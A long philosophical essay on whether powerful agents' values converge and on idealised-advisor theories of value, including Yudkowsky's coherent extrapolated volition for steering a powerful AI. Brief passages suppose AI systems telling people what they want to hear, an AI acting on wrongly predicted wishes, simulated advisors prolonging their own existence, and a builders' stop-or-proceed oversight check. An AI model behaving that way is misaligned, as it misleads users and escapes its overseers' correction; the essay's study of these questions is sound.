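Ammann accepts that sometimes only superficial wants change. Someone who learns to love poetry may just have found a new source of the pleasure he wanted all along. A sceptic could say that every change is like this, but it is implausible that everything people come to care about is a means to something they wanted as infants. A father who would die for his daughter, for example, isn't usually seeking pleasure.

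Ammann counts a change in values as genuine only if it could have gone another way. If it was inevitable, she thinks a critic could describe it as the unfolding of a value the person already had. But if Swinburne's argument were sound and all agents with full knowledge became good, a torturer's conversion would be inevitable, so it wouldn't count as a genuine change in his values. It is more natural to say that his values did change, though predictably.

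### Whether powerful agents would come to agree

If reflection led all agents to the same values, it would matter much less which of them gained unlimited power. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue against such convergence in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, then ask whether most people with power would come to understand what is good and be motivated to bring it about. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people expect this and therefore think that even a world under a single ruler would have quite a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible.

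People now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things help with almost any goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement would break down once technology allowed people to pursue their final goals directly, like the train lines in Alexander's analogy, which share a route and then separate. People also have social reasons to conform. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the American government and a revelation reported by the church's president, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

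Past moral progress is weak evidence too. We judge past values by modern ones, so we would probably think values had improved whichever way history had gone. Some of the progress also came from oppressed groups campaigning for themselves, which future victims may be unable to do. Chickens can't campaign, and designers could build digital minds that enjoy their servitude.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to give people far more opportunity to reflect. Each person might run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years. But people could begin from different intuitions and choose different ways of reflecting. Many would want advice only on how to pursue the views they already have, as politicians choose advisers who agree with them. Others wouldn't follow the advice they got. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that after years of ethical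 reflection he would see no reason to favour her over a stranger, and still buy the present.

They also consider an argument that wealth would make people more altruistic. Most people's selfish wants have diminishing returns, so once someone is very rich, giving money away should eventually do more good by her own standards than spending it on herself. P, who kept 10 and gave away 990, was this sort of person. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of the argument but note that some selfish wants don't have diminishing returns, such as a desire to own as many galaxies as possible. Billionaires have about \$16 trillion between them, which would yield about \$800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about \$50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this is weak evidence about unlimited wealth, but it does suggest that few billionaires are like P.

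Their main argument is meant to work whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, the correct morality would probably seem strange to most people and might demand a lot of them. If internalism is true, believing a moral claim always motivates the believer, so people might avoid learning facts that would make them act against their interests, as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If externalism is true, people could learn the correct morality and not care about it.

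In the internalist case, the argument about protecting one's values also applies to learning. An agent that foresees that learning something would change what it wants may judge that change by its present values and refuse to learn it. This is a problem for extending Swinburne's argument to ordinary agents as they gain power. An agent with unlimited power could remain ignorant for as long as it liked, but it would need some idea of what it was avoiding, and people often learn things before they realise how much the knowledge will affect them.

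If there are no objective moral truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for agents to converge. They consider the view that what is good for people depends on what they would prefer after ideal reflection. People would have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions, whether to care about consistency, and how far they were willing to move from their starting point. Two people could even agree that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has had. Shared human preferences are far too vague to settle such questions. They compare convergence to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

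This argument is convincing against exact agreement. How much that matters depends on whether good futures are a narrow target. If a roughly right future would be nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough, and humans are much more likely to reach it.

### Trade between agents who disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in partial agreement followed by trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups might get nearly everything they want. Groups could also share resources. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, they might create people who are both blissful and wise.

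Trade works less well between groups that want as much as possible of different things. It can also fail between groups with similar values. Two people who both care about worship but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because a temple to one god won't satisfy a believer in the other. People could also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover paid him. If people carried out even a few threats, they could destroy much of the value of the future, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness.

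None of this would help if one agent had unlimited power, since it could take whatever it wanted without offering anything in return. Minority values would survive only if the agent shared them or wanted other people to have what they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentration of power among the main obstacles to trade because the fewer people have power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values.

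Moorhouse and MacAskill use rough numbers to argue against the conclusion that everyone should try to become the one with power. Suppose agents don't converge, and a person with a billionth of the world's power manages to increase it a hundredfold. By her values, the future might go from a hundred-millionth to a millionth as good as it would be if she had all the power, a gain of about one part in a million. They think that if agents do converge, she could achieve more by helping the future go well in general. The comparison assumes that she can't gain anything close to total power, so it doesn't apply to someone who could.

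MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of the best achievable. He used to put it below 1%, and raised it partly because of the possibility of partial agreement and trade. These are personal guesses, and he sets aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one reader asked why anyone should steer towards a narrow target that they will probably miss, rather than make steady improvements to society as it is now. Moorhouse hoped that the two approaches would lead to similar actions, such as avoiding concentrations of power. The reader replied that they can conflict, because the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome.

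Another participant doubted that AI would be much help with moral reflection. Training works best where there is plenty of data or quick feedback, and philosophy has little of either. AI systems might therefore become better at producing plausible arguments than at finding sound ones, and talk people into bad ideas. Someone else was more optimistic, since philosophy, unlike science, needs only thought and doesn't have to wait for experiments, and AI systems had so far seemed fairly good at philosophy. Moorhouse saw no strong reason why an AI system couldn't reason morally as people do, though he agreed that it might instead learn to tell people what they want to hear. People who relied on such a system could reflect for a very long time and change their values considerably without learning anything true.

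## Building an idealised advisor without giving it extra power

As a shortcut for working out what an agent would want after thinking well, philosophers ask what its idealised advisor would wish for it. The aim is to find out what the agent really values, or what is good for it, by improving its perspective without changing its circumstances. By contrast, the ring of Gyges gave the shepherd new options without making him any wiser.

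The idealised advisor is meant to fix the simpler theory that whatever a person wants is good for him. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of someone who wants a strong drug because he doesn't know its long-term effects. We can ask instead what he would want if he knew them. But he might not understand the information, so we also have to give him the ability to understand it. Even then, he may not know which of two films to see without knowing what each would be like for him, so we give him the experience of both.

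By this stage the person we are consulting may have little in common with the one we started with. Suppose we started with a labourer who has no schooling, and his informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's wish to spend the evening on a hard problem is very weak evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

### What the different versions improve

Henry Sidgwick gave an early version in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He considered defining a person's good as what that person would now want if he correctly foresaw and fully imagined the results of every course open to him. Imagining the results matters because a smoker can know the death rates without picturing himself in hospital.

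Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer is a separate being rather than an improved version of the agent. It knows all the non-moral facts, can picture everyone's experiences, reacts consistently, and has no bias or passion towards anyone in particular. Firth used it to define what is morally right. Because it lacks the agent's attachments, it is a poor guide to what the agent values.

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed putting the agent's own wants through "cognitive psychotherapy". In the account Murphy (1999) quotes, a person clearly and repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, and the desire is rational if it survives. In 1989 David Lewis asked what we would want to want if we imagined a thing as fully as possible. An addict who craves heroin may wish he didn't, so on Lewis's account he need not value heroin.

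Michael Smith adds the requirement that the advisor's desires be consistent. Overton (1996), in a review of Smith's essay *Internal Reasons*, explains that a person can look for a more general desire that would justify many of his specific ones, and adopt it if that makes the whole set more coherent. Repeating this may create some desires and destroy others. Smith thinks that fully rational people would all end up with the same set. Overton doesn't see why the process couldn't leave some of his own arbitrary desires untouched, or why he should want to justify them all.

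The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists further candidates, including John McDowell's idealised person, who is perfectly virtuous. He would presumably give excellent advice, but we couldn't use him to find out what a cruel agent values, because we would have supplied his good values ourselves.

In the formula for choice, giving the advisor more information changes only its beliefs $B$, at least at first. Smith's search for coherence changes its values $V$ directly. Suppose a man loves his own children and ignores everyone else's. If his idealised self makes these attitudes more coherent by caring about all children, it has gained a new value rather than discovered one the man already had.

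None of these philosophers makes the advisor richer or stronger, or protects it from punishment. But the examples below show that a philosopher can give the advisor extra power by accident.

### Railton's formula

Peter Railton gave the most careful recipe. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, builds the advisor in three steps:

1. Take an actual person, A. Give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about his body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature that govern them.
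2. The result is A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends.
3. Ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised advisor, knows this. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find drinking clear liquids, and what would happen if Lonnie didn't drink them. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids, and he soon recovers.

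The third step is there because A+ has different needs from A. For example, A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't want more for himself. But if he imagined being in A's place, he might very much want A to learn more. Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set aside his own present wants when he imagines this. Railton treats this as a measurement problem, since giving someone enough knowledge to judge his interests may disturb the psychology we were trying to study. Even asking people about their preferences tends to alter what they report.

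Railton thinks that what A+ wants for A shows what is good for A but doesn't make it good. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them because of the same facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might assign a one in five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium, but the laws of physics make the chance one in five, not her belief.

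The formula is also about what is good for A, which may not be morally good. Railton accepts that some people might be made so that they need unappetising things to flourish. The idealised self of someone like Morriston's D, who wants suffering for its own sake, might well advise him to cause more of it.

Shemmer points out that the recipe doesn't ensure that A+ wants what is good for A. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't show that cleaning it would be good for the neighbour. Similarly, A+ might want things for A that serve A+'s own goals. He needs some standard for adjusting his wishes to A's situation. We could require him to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards A means wanting what is good for A, which is what we were trying to define. This is a serious gap in a definition of "good for A", but it matters less if we only want a rough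 idea of A's values and are willing to assume that people usually wish themselves well.

### The conditional fallacy

A theorist who skips Railton's third step is likely to commit the conditional fallacy. This fallacy can arise whenever someone defines a thing by what would be true under some condition. Robert Johnson explained in 1999 that the mistake is to overlook ways the condition interferes with the thing being defined. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named the fallacy and found it in many philosophers' work, including Firth's writings on knowledge and John Rawls's definition of "good".

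*Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun, 2015) quotes this explanation and gives several examples. In one, a thirsty man holds a glass of petrol that he thinks is gin. He has a reason to find out what is in the glass, but if he were fully informed, he would have no desire to find out, because he would already know. So if he has reason to do only what his informed self would want to do, he has no reason to check the glass.

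Adding an advisor doesn't always help. Kate Manne suggested in 2014 that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her. Hyun imagines Ms Introvert, who gets lonely if she is alone for too long, though any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She has been alone for a long time and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call her friend. But talking to the advisor would exhaust her, and she would no longer be motivated to call.

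Manne replies to the petrol case that the conversation could be very short. The advisor could say only that the glass doesn't contain what the man thinks and ask whether he would like to know more. The man would then want to check. But Hyun stipulates that even the shortest conversation exhausts Ms Introvert. Railton's method avoids this particular problem because A+ never has to meet A. A+ can simply want Ms Introvert to call her friend.

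### The angry squash player

Improvements other than knowledge can also cause trouble. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses in detail a case that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A woman suffers a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her racquet into her opponent's face. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual woman walks over, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent.

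On the example model, an agent should do what its idealised self would do in its place, so the woman should walk over. On the advice model, it should do what its idealised self would want it to do in its actual place. Her idealised self knows about her temper and would want her to leave the court and calm down. This case supports Smith's preference for the advice model, because the actual woman couldn't walk over and keep her temper as her idealised self would.

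In *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, Johnson (1997) defends the example model. He argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that the advice model loses the link between reasons and motivation that both models are supposed to explain. A person could act on a reason, but she might be unable to follow advice.

Tubert answers that the advisor has to treat what the actual agent can do as part of the agent's circumstances. An advisor who does this will never recommend something the agent can't do, which is why the squash player's advisor doesn't tell her to shake hands.

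To decide which parts of a person's mind count as circumstances, Tubert suggests distinguishing motivated desires, which depend on other desires, from unmotivated ones, which don't. If a woman wants to take the Number 5 bus only because she believes it goes to the beach, the advisor can drop that desire on learning that the bus goes elsewhere. The advisor keeps her desire to be at the beach, because she didn't arrive at it by reasoning.

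The distinction works well for the examples of buses and glasses of petrol, but less well for urges. A man's craving for drink may not depend on any other desire, so his advisor has to take it as given. But the distinction doesn't settle whether the advisor should satisfy the craving or plan around it. We also need to know what else the man wants, and how much.

### One drink

Suppose a man used to drink heavily and friends invite him to a bar. His idealised self would go in, have one drink, enjoy it and leave. That evening is worth 3 to him, and staying at home is worth 0. The actual man has a 20% chance of not stopping at one, and a relapse would be worth −20. So for him, going is worth:

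$$0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 20 = 2.4 - 4 = -1.6$$

On the example model he should go, because his idealised self would, but on the advice model he should stay at home, because staying is worth 0 and going has an expected value of −1.6. Both models use the same values, 3 and −20, so the different answers don't reflect a disagreement about what he values.

If $p$ is the chance of a relapse, then going is worth $3(1-p) - 20p$, or $3 - 23p$. This is positive only when $p$ is below 3/23, or about 13%.

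| Who goes to the bar | Chance of relapse | Worth of going | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man on his own | 20% | −1.6 | Stay at home |
| The man with a friend who will take him home | 5% | 1.85 | Go |
| His idealised self | 0% | 3 | Go |

The problem here comes from the advisor's perfect self-control, which is easy to add without noticing when we imagine someone who is "fully rational". Self-control is partly a power, because it lets the idealised self have one drink and go home, which the actual man can't reliably do. Knowledge alone wouldn't cause the problem. A man can know everything about alcohol and still have a 20% chance of relapsing, so an idealised self with only added knowledge would stay at home too.

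In general, the more power or self-control we give an imagined self, the less useful its conduct is as a guide for the actual self. A self with slightly more willpower than the man might still have a 15% risk of relapse and stay at home, so he could safely copy it. A self with unlimited power might remove the craving or make alcohol harmless, and then drink all night. Likewise, what the king would do with unlimited power doesn't show what he should do with a small army.

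The advice model is less sensitive to this, because even a very powerful advisor has to choose from the actual agent's options. We can write $O_A$ for the options of the actual agent, and $V_{A+}$ and $B_{A+}$ for the values and beliefs of the idealised one. Then the advice is:

$$o^{*} = \underset{o \in O_{A}}{\arg\max}\; V_{A+}(o \mid B_{A+})$$

The example model replaces $O_A$ with $O_{A+}$, the options of the idealised self. Extra power makes $O_{A+}$ larger and leaves $O_A$ alone.

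This protection fails if power changes what the advisor wants. For example, R's values change once he is rich. If we give his advisor only better knowledge, it will tell him to sign the binding promise. If we also make the advisor rich, it will want what a rich R wants and tell him not to sign. We would then learn something about how wealth changes R, but not what he values now. So even on the advice model, it is safer not to give the advisor any power.

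### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed using people's idealised wishes to direct a very powerful AI system, an approach he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In his original essay, extrapolating people's volition meant working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.

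A later account on a reference site about AI alignment, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes three improvements and illustrates each of them:

- **Knowledge.** A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but there is only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because you think he would ask for it if he knew.
- **Arguments.** A man wants revenge on the Capulets, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations would change his mind.
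- **Self-knowledge.** Someone believes she wants to ban green shoes out of the goodness of her heart. If she could see a printout of her emotions, she would notice her bitterness towards people who wear them and think again.

The last improvement also includes better self-control, though Arbital notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Assuming perfect self-control misled us about the man at the bar, but it needn't mislead us here, as long as the AI works out what the improved people would want done and doesn't have everyone imitate them.

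The AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Nearly everyone would presumably still not want to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People might never agree about pizza toppings, so it should leave toppings alone. If the method found no agreement even about the paperclips, Arbital recommends suspecting that the method is flawed.

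Agreement can take into account how much people care, so a few who care intensely about something may outweigh a majority who hardly care. Arbital's example is cruelty to animals. Most people would gain very little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. One way to arrange this is Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which gives each viewpoint limited influence and allows most of it to be used on the issues most important to that viewpoint.

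This arrangement has a flaw if the negotiators start from the wrong place. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out that Bostrom's original version gives each party a random chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Let a good future be worth 1 to the others, an empty one 0, and hell −100. If talks fail, the others can expect:

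$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

This is worse than nothing for everyone else, so they would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. The 1% would have this leverage because the designers had put an imaginary chance of absolute power into the procedure. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to use that starting point.

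### The power to carry out the wishes

CEV separates the source of the wishes from the system that acts on them. The extrapolated people are predictions that the AI makes about what improved versions of us would want. They can't do anything. The AI chooses from its own enormous option set and uses its own knowledge, but it ranks the outcomes by their values:

$$o^{*} = \underset{o \in O_{\text{AI}}}{\arg\max}\; V_{\text{people}+}(o \mid B_{\text{AI}})$$

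This assumes that their wishes can be combined into one ranking, at least where they agree. If the man at the bar had no help, his idealised self would want him to stay at home. With a powerful AI available, the same idealised self might want it to cure the craving first. The man's values are the same in both cases, and the advice changes because the AI can do more than he can alone.

The AI could therefore be unsafe even if the wishes are good, because it might predict them wrongly, or predict them correctly and do something else. Partly for this reason, Arbital describes CEV as far too hard a target for anyone's first advanced AI. CEV's advocates would begin with a system that carries out limited tasks.

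The people who build the AI have power too. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build it. They might have looked at the result before letting the AI act, been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and overruled it. But without looking, they might have missed a fault that would turn their world into paperclips. As a compromise, one person could look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". To keep any other information from getting out, that person might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop".

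The builders also decide whose wishes count. Arbital proposes everyone alive, with equal weight, as a simple choice that people could agree on before anyone knows the result. A reader of the page objected that there are other such choices. A rich person might suggest weighting people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. The reader added that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, and so would be a poor way to get their cooperation.

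Arbital also considers what the builders should do if most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and would happily own artificial people as slaves. The AI would first work out everyone's extrapolated wishes, then use those of the project's contributors to determine whether they would approve or reject the result. If they would reject it, the AI would start again and leave out any part of anyone's extrapolated mind that wouldn't care about others if it had unchecked power. It would then repeat the check, and shut down if the contributors would still reject the result.

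To apply that filter, the AI would have to predict how each person would behave with unlimited power. P would pass, but R would fail because he becomes selfish once he is rich, and the AI would discard some or all of his wishes. Yet R never gets the power under CEV, and while he is poor, he wants exactly what P wants.

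## Deciding how far to trust an idealised self

An idealised advisor is useful only if it could exist, at least in principle, and if the actual agent has reason to listen to it. Philosophers have doubted both. Some of their objections require only a more modest advisor. Others suggest that an agent has many idealised selves and must choose among them before it can take any advice.

### A mind that has lived every life

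Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining a person's good by what she would want if fully informed is unworkable. People can judge some lives only by living them, so her fully informed self would need first-hand experience of every life open to her. But having one experience can rule out another. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates this with first kisses. A person has many possible first kisses, but a fully informed self who had already experienced a dozen couldn't find out what the next would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

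Perhaps the advisor could live each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end and compare the lives. Without the forgetting, its verdict might depend on which life it lived first. Sobel objects that remembering a life alongside hundreds of others isn't like living it. A nun's years of prayer may have seemed full to her but seem dull to an advisor who also remembers being a racing driver. Sobel also worries that recovering so many memories at once might drive the advisor mad. Stipulating that it stays sane might make it too unlike the agent.

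Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubts that one mind could appreciate every life. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it might have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

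Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments count only against an advisor who knows everything about the agent's options, not against one who knows everything the agent is capable of knowing. This second advisor is a good replacement for the first, but it is less helpful for questions about unlimited power. Many of the outcomes that such power adds are unlike anything in human experience, and this advisor knows least about those.

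Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson gave another reply in 2013 when considering whether Sobel's objections damage CEV, the proposal to direct an AI system by people's idealised wishes. A definition of value has to give the right answer in every case, but a method for finding out what people value only has to be accurate enough. An advisor with some gaps in its experience may still know much more than the agent does.

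### Why the agent should care

Rosati's other objection, in Norlin's summary, is that even if the advisor exists, the agent may have no reason to care what the advisor wants. Suppose a tactless man keeps pointing out his friends' faults. His advisor has to feel empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and so it wants him to stop. But if the man has no empathy himself, he may be as unmoved as a woman who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary version of herself who loves it would order the chocolate pie.

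Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why this would be a serious loss. These theories are attractive because they make a person's good depend on something in her, which explains why she cares about it. Adding a general desire to pursue her own good doesn't help, because we can then ask why she should have that desire.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the tactless man would like to be kinder, the advice appeals to a desire he already has. If he has no such ideal, this reply doesn't help, and the advisor is describing somebody else's values.

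Sobel also worries that a vastly improved self might think the agent would be better off dead, much as people might think they would be better off dead if an accident left them with severe brain damage. The improved self could reach this verdict merely because the agent's life is so much worse than its own, even if the agent's life is good.

Suppose the agent's life is worth 10 to the agent, death is worth 0, and the advisor's own life is worth 1,000. An advisor who measures from its own position sees the agent's life as a loss of 990. But the agent's choice is between 10 and 0, so living is better. Yudkowsky made a similar reply in a discussion of Muehlhauser and Williamson's work. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so their ratings shift with their starting point and can become inconsistent. Any process that produced consistent values would have to remove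 this effect, and the advisor could then use an accurate model of how the actual person experiences her life.

Another participant thought the advisor would recommend not death but raising the agent to the advisor's own level. An ordinary person usually couldn't do this, but an agent with unlimited power could.

Some of the difference in outlook may be harder to remove. Murphy quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations these theories idealise away play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A woman who expects about eighty summers may treasure each one partly because she will have so few. An advisor who remembers millions of summers knows how she feels but may not share the feeling.

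### The same facts in different forms

In 1988, J. David Velleman raised a different problem for Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person confronts a desire with vivid information. The same fact can be put in many forms, and people respond differently to each. Loeb shares this worry. For example, a patient who hears that 90% of people survive an operation may want it, while one who hears that 10% die may refuse.

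The advisor could receive each fact in every form, but then somebody has to decide how much of each form to provide. Carlsmith describes a man who is about to spend \$10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows the money could save several lives through a malaria charity. If he vividly imagined those lives, he would donate. But he could also vividly imagine the piano for an hour. Asking him to imagine more vividly therefore favours the charity only if we have already decided what he should imagine.

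Sobel's later work offers a partial answer. He thinks the information should give the agent an accurate idea of what each option would be like, which counts against misleading presentations. This works well when the agent is choosing between its own experiences. It helps the man with the piano less, because knowing exactly what playing it would be like doesn't tell him how to weigh his pleasure against a stranger's life.

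### Why idealise at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked why someone who thinks that people's attitudes create value would appeal to improved attitudes rather than their actual ones. People change a watch's battery because there is a correct time and they want the watch to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason. By analogy, Enoch argues, if things are valuable because people want them, it is odd to replace their actual wants with better-informed ones. He suspects that philosophers do this because their theories would otherwise give implausible results.

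According to Sobel, Enoch considers several justifications for idealising. One is that it might give more plausible results, but Enoch thinks a theory needs a further reason for its structure. Another is that it matches what people do, since they often try to learn more before deciding whether something is good. But Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He allows that his objection doesn't apply to philosophers who openly propose a revised idea of value. This is a large concession, because several of the best-known defenders of idealised advisors do that.

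Sobel's own answer is that a desire based on a false picture isn't really for the thing the person will get. A woman who desperately wants to marry her school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a different marriage from the one she would have. Information corrects her picture of the marriage, and her response to the accurate picture still determines what is good for her. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester can clean the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavours without any idea of which flavour ought to win.

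He also doubts that anybody chose full information to get the results they wanted, since critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want. He thinks advice from a better-informed self doesn't have to feel alien, because people in a strange town happily ask the locals where to eat.

This is a good defence of improving the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't obviously justify making the advisor more coherent, more patient or kinder, because a person could understand an option accurately without being any of these things. The easiest advisor to defend is therefore one who differs from the agent only in knowing what the options are like.

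*Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's 1994 paper, quotes Enoch's objection and raises the question of how relevant it is to CEV. If we only want to measure what an agent already values, and the agent has definite values, then improving the advisor makes sense because there is a fact for it to track.

### Many idealised selves

A person's outlook changes over the years, so an advisor based on her at twenty may disagree with one based on her at sixty. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. A 2022 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese* argues that the problem may arise even for a person at a single moment.

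Learning more removes some options and adds others. Someone may stop wanting to be a famous athlete when he learns how dull the training is, but he may also learn that he would love kiwi fruit, Morris dancing and many other things he had never considered. The paper's main example is a woman called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, friends, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. Her idealised self might be a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. It might also be a terrorist who blows up coal-fired power stations and finds this meaningful, sociable and intellectually stimulating. All four of these selves start from her present wants. The biologist and the climate scientist would probably get on, but the terrorist would despise their comfortable lives, and they would be horrified by the terrorist's violence.

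One could choose the idealised self that keeps most of Greenie's present values. The paper objects that it is unclear whether to count values by their number, their strength or how long she has had them. It also argues that each idealised self is equally her, and that her present self has no special authority, since it may be mistaken, which is why we idealise. These are good objections if we want to know what Greenie ought to do, but they have less force if we want to know what she values now, because then we are looking for closeness to her present values.

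Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament based on Bostrom's. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade on her behalf. The parliament deals with disagreement between the versions. It also avoids the amnesia, since no member has to live more than one life. But no member can compare all the lives, and a random selection might fill the parliament with versions driven mad by their experiences. The simulated people might also be real enough to deserve moral concern. Participants in the discussion added that the members might not care about the person they represent. They might debate forever to prolong their own existence, or vote for whatever would make her most like themselves.

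The result also depends on the voting rule. Suppose seven of Greenie's idealised selves rank three careers as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Terrorist | Investor | Biologist |
| 2 | Biologist | Investor | Terrorist |
| 2 | Investor | Biologist | Terrorist |

If each self votes only for its first choice, terrorism wins with three votes, although four of the seven rank it last. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, investing wins with nine points and the other two careers get six each. The voting rule changes the winner even though Greenie's values stay the same. The *Synthese* paper says that some voting procedure could probably avoid deadlock, but it objects that a vote among hypothetical selves might have little connection to what motivates the actual Greenie. It concludes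 that she is free to choose which idealised self to trust, so her decision about what to do is partly a decision about what kind of person to be.

### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values. He examined a view he had roughly held himself, that something is valuable for an agent because the agent would favour it after some process of idealisation. On this view, the idealised self creates the value by favouring the thing, whereas Swinburne's all-knowing being recognises values that exist anyway.

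He begins with an AI system that wants paperclips, with this goal written in one part of its program. Its designers could make it far more knowledgeable without changing the goal, but they wouldn't need an idealised version to learn what it values, because they could read the goal. He assumes that humans have no such part and that their wants, beliefs and habits are tangled together. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into definite values, so there is no original goal to check the result against.

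Full information probably wouldn't fit in a human brain, so Joe Carlsmith imagines an idealised self with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him its favourite world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines and compute something he has no concept for. Galaxy Joe describes this as a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and mentions abstract jazz. Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

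If Carlsmith went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, he would agree with galaxy Joe. But he would also agree with the result of any other process that changed his values, including a blow to the head. He considers a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. After reading it, he would think it had helped him see more clearly, while his present self might call it brainwashing. So we can't tell from his later approval whether the novel taught him something or damaged him.

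Shemmer argues that what an informed self could reasonably want someone to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to them. Galaxy Joe can't convey what is good about the mirrors, so perhaps it can't reasonably expect Carlsmith to want them, though it might still ask him to build them on trust.

### Who chooses the process?

Carlsmith looks for a way to pick the right process of idealisation. One approach is to pick it without consulting anyone's attitudes, and the most natural candidate is giving the person full information. But the order in which she learns things might affect what she ends up valuing. In ordinary life, someone might meet a libertarian who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, and acquire many of her opinions. Learning more facts also doesn't settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sakes. Carlsmith also asks what a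 dog would want with full information. An owner deciding whether to have his old dog put down probably wouldn't defer to a galaxy-sized mind that had started out as the dog, and it isn't obvious why humans should be different.

Another approach is to use whatever process the person now endorses. She may be torn about this too, and her choice might depend on her mood or what she ate for breakfast. This approach also gives her opinions about the process a strange priority over her other wants. The man who enjoyed his brother's failures also wanted to be free of envy, and we would still need to explain why that wish should take priority over his enjoyment. And if the right process is whichever one she chooses, she can never be wrong about it, even if it would have her give up something she loves.

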